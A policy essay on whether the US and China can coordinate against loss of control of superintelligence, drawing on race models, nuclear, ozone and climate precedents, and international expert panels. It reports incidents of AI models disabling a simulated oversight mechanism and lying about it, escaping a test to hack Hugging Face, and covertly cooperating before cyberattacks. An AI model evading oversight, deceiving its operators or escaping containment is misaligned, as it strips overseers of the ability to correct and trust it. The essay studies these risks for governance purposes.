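The danger gives a country a reason to pause if its restraint makes catastrophe less likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. If two equally capable countries compete for a winner-take-all prize, with little uncertainty about the technology, a joint pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, a country should pause even if its rival races.

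Most people would probably call extinction more than nine times as bad as victory is good, so the second result seems to favour pausing unilaterally. But it depends on a generous assumption in Roussel and colleagues' formulas that a country that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of finishing first in perfect safety. This describes careful development better than a moratorium. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, the harm from catastrophe would cancel out, as in Tan's argument. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

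Their results for unequal rivals are more useful. If one country has a lead big enough to win 95% of the time when both make the same choice, it gains nothing by racing. The country behind should keep racing unless losing control is at least about 3.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The leading country might therefore be sensible to pause and still fail to persuade its rival to stop.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, extends a model of the race to include risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

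### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Governments that race can also choose how many precautions to take. The best-known model of that choice comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works in four steps:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
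3. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first powerful AI.
4. With probability *s*, the AI works. The winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

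Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds δ to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With full enmity and μ at 2, two teams would both choose complete safety, but five teams would each choose 0.4, making the chance of disaster 60%.

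If teams know their own capabilities, weaker teams take more risks. With two teams and the same figures, each sets its safety level at half its capability, and the chance of disaster is one in three.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A fully hostile leader that is 0.2 ahead can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, because above that the second team could overtake it by dropping all its precautions. The chance of disaster rises to five in twelve, or about 42%.

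| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in all three cases. But the last column shows that when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, teams that know their own capability may be safer if they know their rivals' too. All the teams understand that a disaster would ruin them, but most accept some risk of one.

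In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so no team can promise to slow down if the others do. Their result therefore may not mean that the United States and China should keep their progress secret from each other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for such conditions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

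The outcome depends on a measure of how dangerous racing is. If that measure is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a safe pace is stable and all-out racing is not. Between these two thresholds, either can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half speed (*g* = 0.5), the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger is 0.9 and the leading firm considers slowing down while its rival races. The leader would get 0.3448 by racing throughout and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival caught up and then racing. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the leader racing. Slowing down would be worthwhile if the rival also agreed to a safe pace once it caught up.

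Secrecy makes such restraint harder. If a firm can hide its newest models for a year, and safety research moves at half speed, it can gain a lead of six months of full-speed development before its rival notices. At moderate levels of danger, a safe pace may therefore last only if firms reveal their progress quickly enough.

Each paper could be right about a different situation. News that a rival is close behind may lead a government to skip safety tests if it has no agreement with that rival. If the two have an agreement, the same information lets each check that the other is complying. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profits, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They note that restraint would be easier if the players also cared about the harm to society, as most governments presumably do.

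### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even governments that agree a catastrophe is possible may not know how close they can safely get to it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in an experiment about climate change, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten people decided how much of their own money to contribute to a common effort. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone in it suffered a large loss.

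Some groups knew the threshold was exactly 150 contributions, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss, even when they were unsure how large it would be, but cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't know the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the same pattern across several experiments, with catastrophe "all but guaranteed" when the threshold was uncertain.

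If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have contributed 135, the tenth player's 15 contributions determine whether everyone suffers the loss. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more contribution reduces the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. The contributor pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with nine others, so each player is tempted to let the others pay, and the group is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

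The amount of uncertainty matters too. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed if the range of possible thresholds was narrower than a certain width and fail if it was wider. Their experiment strongly supported the prediction. An uncertain threshold still produced more cooperation than no threshold.

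Superintelligence has a similar problem, because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people can no longer control it. Two governments could agree that building an uncontrollable system would be fatal, and each could still decide that its next model would probably be safe. A treaty could set a definite limit on training compute, which would make violations clear. But governments would still not know how dangerous it was to exceed the limit slightly, so they would still be tempted to do it.

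The experiment is only a rough guide to how governments would behave. Its players risked small sums and played in groups of ten, whereas the AI race has only two main rivals, so each government's choice has a much larger effect on the outcome. In the climate game, generous players could also make up for a selfish one, but a single government that builds an AI it can't control is enough to cause the disaster, whatever the others do. This removes the temptation to leave restraint to others.

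If the findings carry over, governments may not need to determine how bad losing control would be, since uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm. They would benefit more from narrowing down which capabilities make an AI system impossible to stop.

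## How governments agreed, or failed to agree, about earlier dangers

Governments have sometimes limited a danger before they knew how serious it was, and sometimes failed to limit one they understood well. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to put atomic energy under international control. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1985 and 1987 governments agreed to protect the ozone layer while scientists were still arguing about it. They have done much less about climate change, though the science is far stronger than it was for ozone then.

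### Epistemic communities

One explanation for such agreements is that experts persuade several governments of the same thing. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject calls a network of such experts an epistemic community. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to promote. Economists who all believe in good statistics but disagree about what causes inflation would not qualify, because shared trust in the scientific method isn't enough.

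Haas starts from the fact that officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem often don't know what their country's interests are. A minister who has never heard of the ozone layer has to ask someone what the country would lose without it. If ministers in several countries ask members of the same network of experts, they get the same answer, and their policies tend to converge. Some of the experts also take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, so their view can outlast the ministers who first asked for it.

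Haas sets limits on the theory. Officials often don't seek expert advice until there is a crisis. When experts are divided, politics tends to decide policy, and the balance of power between states limits what even united experts can achieve. The theory therefore predicts little about superintelligence at present, because experts disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

It is also hard to tell whether experts changed a government's mind or the government picked experts who already agreed with it. The best evidence that experts changed its mind would be the government acting against what it had previously thought were its interests.

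### The plan to control atomic energy

The danger of the atomic bomb was clear by 1946, because two had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the year before. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) gave the US government three reasons to seek international control. The bomb was vastly more destructive than earlier weapons, there was no adequate defence against it, and no country could keep a monopoly on it. The last reason was the most disputed. Two senior American science officials had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but the first Soviet test, in August 1949, still surprised most of US intelligence.

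The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission with 12 members, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Scientists from all 12 met almost daily in August 1946 to consider whether atomic energy could be controlled. According to the Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), they found no scientific reason to suppose that "effective control is not technologically feasible", but deliberately left open whether it was politically feasible. The Soviet scientist voted for their report but called most of its conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because the scientists had limited information.

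Their work showed which stages of bomb-making outsiders could check. Inspectors with full access could guard against theft from uranium mines fairly easily. At the plants that enrich uranium, measurements were too imprecise to show whether any was missing. Finding a secret bomb workshop was "almost impossible", so an international agency would have to stop anyone from accumulating the fuel.

Barnard and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in March. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, and doubted that good scientists would want such dreary work. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Inspectors would then not have to judge why a government had an enrichment plant, because any such plant under national control would break the rules.

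The plan would have ended the United States' monopoly on atomic weapons. Dean Acheson's committee, which had commissioned the report, estimated that the information needed just to discuss it might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its own programme and admit foreigners to its mines and laboratories.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first big risk. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, made the plan harder for Moscow to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that he wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up much, and punishment that no country could veto. Five days after Baruch presented these terms, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks,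 which only the United States had, within three months.

The American offer was not entirely sincere either. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up hope of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, as was the Soviet Union. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough.

Stalin and President Truman both believed the atomic bomb was dangerous, and both had reason to race. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, so he clearly took its power seriously. But he feared an American monopoly more than the weapon itself. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

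The files also show how little a scientist could change. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that their position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin publicly called for strict international control, and Soviet diplomats added inspection to their proposals. Skobeltsyn may have improved the Soviet wording, but the bomb programme continued. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told an American at the time that his country wanted to pursue its policies without "interference or control from the outside".

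On 14 December the UN General Assembly unanimously called for the elimination of atomic weapons and for inspections to protect countries that complied. The Soviet foreign minister had suggested much of the text. About two weeks later the Commission voted on Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, it had effectively failed. The December resolution shows that governments can vote unanimously for the same wording and still disagree about how to carry it out. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and by 1959 it and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000.

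### The hotline and the partial test ban

The 1963 agreements succeeded partly because they attempted much less. During the missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev later announced over Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, partly to save time. Both governments had suffered from the delays, and each knew that the other had too, so the danger of slow messages was close to common knowledge.

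The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link in June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It cost little, neither side had to give up any weapons, and either could check that it worked by sending a test message. The hotline is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate to prevent an accidental war, but weak evidence that they would restrain their weapons programmes.

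Banning nuclear tests took longer. Scientists had been finding strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth since the 1950s. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on a network of monitoring stations that could detect most tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then stopped testing for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats this pause as a partial success that later failed.

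The experts' agreement had not settled what to do about underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The governments broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Both sides could detect tests in the air from abroad, as American aircraft had detected fallout from the first Soviet bomb.

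That made the treaty easy to check, and countries gave up little by accepting it. It greatly reduced fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s. France and China refused to sign, and both later tested bombs in the atmosphere.

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that a community of American experts played a key part in creating an international understanding of nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on experts' theories and models to judge what one would be like. This offers some hope for agreement on superintelligence, which leaders must also judge before seeing it. The comparison is limited, though, because nuclear theorists could draw on the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and on measurements from hundreds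 of test explosions.

### The ozone agreements

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

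When governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer was well supported, but there was no clear evidence of damage. The US National Academy of Sciences had even lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss, from around 16% in 1979 to 2% to 4% in 1984. The convention required no cuts in CFCs. Governments promised only to cooperate on research, share information and consider further measures.

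Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third each spring. Nobody had predicted such a large hole, and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs, unusual winds or the solar cycle had caused it. In September 1987, before this was settled, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Aircraft were still flying into the hole to measure its chemistry, and the results, which strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs, came out two weeks after the signing.

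To agree on the Montreal Protocol, governments needed to believe that CFCs might be dangerous, and enough of them did. They didn't need proof that damage had occurred or agreement on how bad it would become. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed, although Soviet negotiators secured an allowance for factories already under construction.

The economics made agreement much easier. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term, while the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country took part. In the race described earlier, this meant the United States did better by holding back whatever its rivals did. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could hope to sell the substitutes.

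The Montreal Protocol required governments to report their production of CFCs, but scientists could also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers found that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the extra gas to eastern China. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

This case best supports Haas's argument. Chemists and atmospheric scientists identified a threat that no minister could have noticed, and many of them promoted the same remedy. The United States may only have been following its interests, since the cuts would benefit it far more than they cost, but it would not have known that without the scientists.

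### Climate change

For decades, climate science has had most of what Haas's theory requires. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research, was already certain that human emissions were increasing greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990.

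In 1992 more than 150 governments signed a convention to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without agreeing on how much warming was dangerous. Industrial countries accepted binding limits on emissions under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the United States never ratified it. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that seriously harmed the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. Many of those senators may have accepted the science, but they objected to paying for emissions cuts while competitors did not.

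Fossil fuels still provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, so cutting them affects almost every industry. A country that cuts its emissions bears most of the cost but shares the benefit with everyone. Outsiders can estimate national emissions fairly well, so problems with verification explain little of the weak response to climate change. Some leaders, including President Trump, also reject the science, so governments can disagree about a danger even when experts agree.

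### Agreement without verification

Governments can sign a ban without intending to keep it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but includes no inspections. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear arsenal made them less useful, so it gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

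In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Other governments couldn't be certain what had happened even though people had died, and an accident with AI might be just as easy to disguise.

### Whether shared belief came first

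| Case | Danger, and who established it | Did the rivals believe it? | Cost of acting | What others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | The bomb's power, shown by its use | Yes, but each feared the other's bomb most | Very high | Mines and plants, with intrusive access | No agreement |
| Hotline, 1963 | Slow messages, experienced by both leaders | Yes | Very low | Whether the line worked | A lasting link |
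| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout, measured by scientists | Yes | Low | Tests above ground | Less fallout, more underground tests |
| Ozone, 1985–87 | Damage from CFCs, predicted by chemists | Partly | Low | Gases in the air, reported production | CFCs almost eliminated |
| Climate change, from 1992 | Warming, established by many sciences | Mostly, in official texts | High | National emissions | Emissions still rising |
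| Biological weapons, 1972 | Deliberate epidemics, studied in weapons programmes | Probably, but the Soviet Union still wanted the weapons | Low for the United States | Very little | Secret violation |

Shared belief in a danger was not enough to make governments act together. The United States and the Soviet Union both believed in the bomb's power before they negotiated over it, and most governments had accepted the basic climate science before they missed their emissions targets. In both cases acting required sacrifices, and each government worried that others would gain by doing less.

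It is harder to say whether shared belief was necessary. In the ozone case, governments made their first agreements on a shared suspicion, and firm belief came later. They had arranged to review the science, and the evidence from 1987 and 1988 led them to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. The prospect of regulation also gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which made deeper cuts cheaper. Governments signed the biological weapons ban without a shared commitment to it, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union.

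These few famous cases can't establish a rule. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the atomic negotiations are a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. Still, in the successful cases, governments took a first step that they could accept even if the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared, and outsiders could usually tell whether they had taken it.

### Where the comparisons with superintelligence fail

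In each of the four main cases, officials could measure a physical effect: a destroyed city, strontium in teeth, a hole in the ozone layer or a rising temperature. Superintelligence has produced no such effect, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI's accident risks depend more on theory and can sound far-fetched.

Governments also owned the bombs they negotiated over in 1946 and 1963, and could stop a test with an order. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a government that signed an agreement would have to impose it on them. The CFC makers were private too, but they could sell another refrigerant, while an AI company has no obvious replacement for its most capable model.

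The expected gains from AI are much larger than those from CFCs, and they are spread across more of the economy than anyone in 1946 could be sure the gains from atomic energy would be. Climate change is the closest comparison in this respect, and a discouraging one. The military incentive to develop AI may also last longer than the incentive to build more nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful.

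Some differences between superintelligence and earlier dangers make agreement easier. The United States controlled its atomic bombs, so its monopoly protected it. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten its makers too, much as a thinner ozone layer exposes the people who make CFCs. Gromyko could fairly say that Baruch's plan would leave the United States with the finished weapon. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so a halt would not leave any country with a finished one, though it would still favour whichever country was ahead.

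The most serious difference is that governments could learn from failure in the earlier cases. The missile crisis ended without a war, and the two governments then set up the hotline. The first ozone limits were too weak, but governments had years to tighten them, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might not be able to negotiate a stricter treaty afterwards. Governments could still begin with a modest agreement, but they would have to tighten it before a failure showed it was too weak.

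## Scientific panels, expert dialogues and incidents as sources of a common view

To act on superintelligence before it causes a disaster, governments need another way to learn about the danger. They can ask scientists from many countries to assess the evidence, let their experts meet unofficially, or learn from a smaller accident. To reach a common view, each government has to be convinced of the danger and see that the others are convinced too. By December 2026, American and Chinese scientists had agreed on a good deal, but their governments' positions reflected far less of that agreement.

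### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The result was the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Those members commented on drafts, but the writers decided what to change. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

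The contributors hold differing views. The senior advisers included both Stuart Russell and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, and another sceptic, Sayash Kapoor, was in the writing group.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. To cause this, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing. They found early signs of the relevant abilities in laboratories. One model, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. But they judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because the systems failed at longer tasks.

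Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. This is a fair account, but it contains no probability, so an official who put the risk at 1% and another who put it at 40% could both finish the chapter without changing their minds. They might still agree that the danger is possible, which is roughly the basis on which governments signed the first ozone convention.

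The report also dated quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and wrote that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In July, five months after publication, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. People stopped them, so the incident fell well short of loss of control as the report defines it, but it would have surprised an official who relied on the February edition.

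British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. The first edition had named the US Commerce Department, but Bengio says the US government commented on drafts of the second and then declined to sign it. The department did not explain why. It may have objected to the content, or the Trump administration may have wanted to avoid another international commitment. A government can welcome a report partly because it makes that government look responsible. In China, the state-run China Daily drew attention to the report's mention of the country's AI safety framework and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

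Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a government can back the report without committing itself to the contents. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. This process is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but they cannot easily deny afterwards that they accepted the text. The independence of Bengio and colleagues makes their report better evidence about AI, but it also makes the report weaker evidence of what any government believes.

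They also make no policy recommendations. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio argues that AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which leaves the next step "in the hands of the policymakers".

### The UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It approved the panel's 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, notes that members serve until February 2029 and must report every year. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. All members serve in a personal capacity, including two from China and two from the United States,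 although the US government voted against the appointments.

The American vote is consistent with Michael Kratsios's refusal to let international organisations control AI, but the panel has no such power. Its mandate is to assess evidence and record where scientists agree and disagree, without telling governments what to do.

The panel released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July. It found that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that the risk of losing control grows significantly as systems gain more freedom to act. The assessment also covers crop forecasts, children's toys and medical mistranslations in Tigrinya, and mentions superintelligence only in passing. This breadth is understandable because the panel answers to the whole General Assembly, and most member states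 build no frontier models and have more immediate concerns. According to the panel's press release, a comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

The panel can also respond to events between its annual reports. On 21 September it published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". He and his colleagues had listed nearly the same conditions in February, but at that time they thought current systems lacked the capability.

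Both the evidence and the definition of loss of control had changed since February. The UN panel's brief defines it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel dropped the Safety Report's requirement that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, so a model that evaded its operators for an afternoon might meet the brief's definition but not the report's. Two governments could therefore each cite a respected scientific body on "loss of control" and mean very different events. The panel did not infer from the break-in that a severe loss of control would occur, nor did it treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

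The panel has two weaknesses as a source of shared belief. The resolution that created it excludes military AI, where governments have some of their strongest reasons to race. The panel also relies largely on published research, so it cannot vouch for secret evidence it has not seen, and it acknowledges that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

### Dialogues and statements

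Scientists who meet unofficially can be much more specific than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together researchers from China and Western countries since October 2023. Participants have included Bengio, Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award (the field's highest prize), and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

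In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several red lines, meaning AI capabilities, behaviours or uses that nobody should allow. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others covered systems that seek undue power or deceive their makers. At a later meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

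Neither government has signed anything so precise. The meetings may also reduce suspicion, because a Chinese scientist who hears an American colleague describe the same fear in private has some reason to think it is sincere. But the participants cannot speak for their governments. They also tend to be people who already took the danger seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other scientists think.

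*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries after a broader meeting in Singapore in May. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Two others came from CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry that had rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority six months earlier.

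The contributors agreed that scientists should work on tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and on ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to oversee other AI. Casper and Mindermann describe models that undermine human control as an early warning of worse to come. They also argue that rivals can share much of this research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. That makes agreement easier to reach, but it also makes the agreement weaker evidence of alarm, because someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can still want better tests.

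The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Earlier, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading laboratory stopped. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but committed them to no specific action. None of the three signed the 2025 Statement at its launch.

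Yao and Zhang did sign it, as did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The political range is impressive, but Bannon and Rice had both left office, so their signatures are weak evidence of what the US government believes.

### Whether agreement among scientists has reached officials

Scientists from both countries took part in all of these efforts. The two governments' involvement differed more.

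| Effort | US government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Commented on drafts, declined to sign | Nominated an adviser |
| UN panel | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| International Dialogues | No formal role | No formal role |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | No agency among the contributors | Staff of a ministry think tank contributed |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Former officials signed | No formal role |

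These are not five independent scientific opinions, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped steer the Singapore meeting, and takes part in the Dialogues. Yao, Zhang and Russell advised on the Safety Report and also helped steer the Singapore meeting. The overlap also helps, because it gives the two countries something close to what Haas calls an epistemic community, with experts who trust one another and can give both governments the same advice.

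There is some evidence that such advice reaches China's leaders. Sheehan traced Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control to a 2021 ethics document. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who helped steer the Singapore meeting, headed the committee that wrote it. But the document is older than the Dialogues, so the phrase can't have come from them. China's votes and nominations are weaker evidence of concern, because China wants the UN to have a larger role in AI whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

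The Trump administration has mostly kept its distance from these efforts. On the day the UN panel published its brief, Trump insisted that robots would not attack people any time soon. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told governments that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". The United States is a permanent member of the Council, so its diplomats also received this warning.

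American officials may be learning about the danger from their own experts instead. In August, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but would not publish it. The framework might reflect serious concern, but Chinese officials cannot read it, so it does nothing to convince them that Washington is worried.

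### How a crisis could lead to coordination

An accident might persuade governments even if scientists cannot. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study from the London think tank Chatham House, that foresight alone has rarely produced lasting international rules. They think the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Better-designed summits would not change either position. A crisis might, because it gives governments more to lose by not acting, forces them to decide quickly, and weakens those who would otherwise block a deal.

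Wilkinson and colleagues study three crises:

- The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and to the Basel III rules for banks.
- The WannaCry attacks of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world and demanded payment, led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity authorities and helped clarify which state behaviour was unacceptable.
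- The COVID-19 pandemic produced a disjointed response, which they treat as a warning.

They conclude that a crisis leads to better rules when governments can use institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. They also mention the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which fits this conclusion well. Swedish instruments detected the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted to the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency was already almost 30 years old, and its members adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the accident.

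Most of their recommendations are therefore for things to do before a crisis:

- Governments should draft treaties in advance, including red lines, so that they can adopt them quickly.
- AI safety institutes should have the money and legal authority to act in an emergency, with conditions set beforehand for using it.
- Engineers should build tools to shut down a model, interrupt a spreading failure or distribute a repair.
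- Officials and experts should prepare to explain a crisis without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.
- Diplomats and technical experts should set up back-channels with their foreign counterparts.
- Companies should share more with governments, because they hold most of the data on AI failures.

The summer of 2026 was a small test of the theory. Hiscott and colleagues report that members of the US Congress demanded urgent action after the July break-ins. By the end of September, Trump had signed the voluntary accord with AI companies, and the United States and China had announced their incident channel. The timing supports Wilkinson and colleagues, but Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI, so the break-ins cannot fully explain these steps. The results were modest, and a worse accident might have achieved more.

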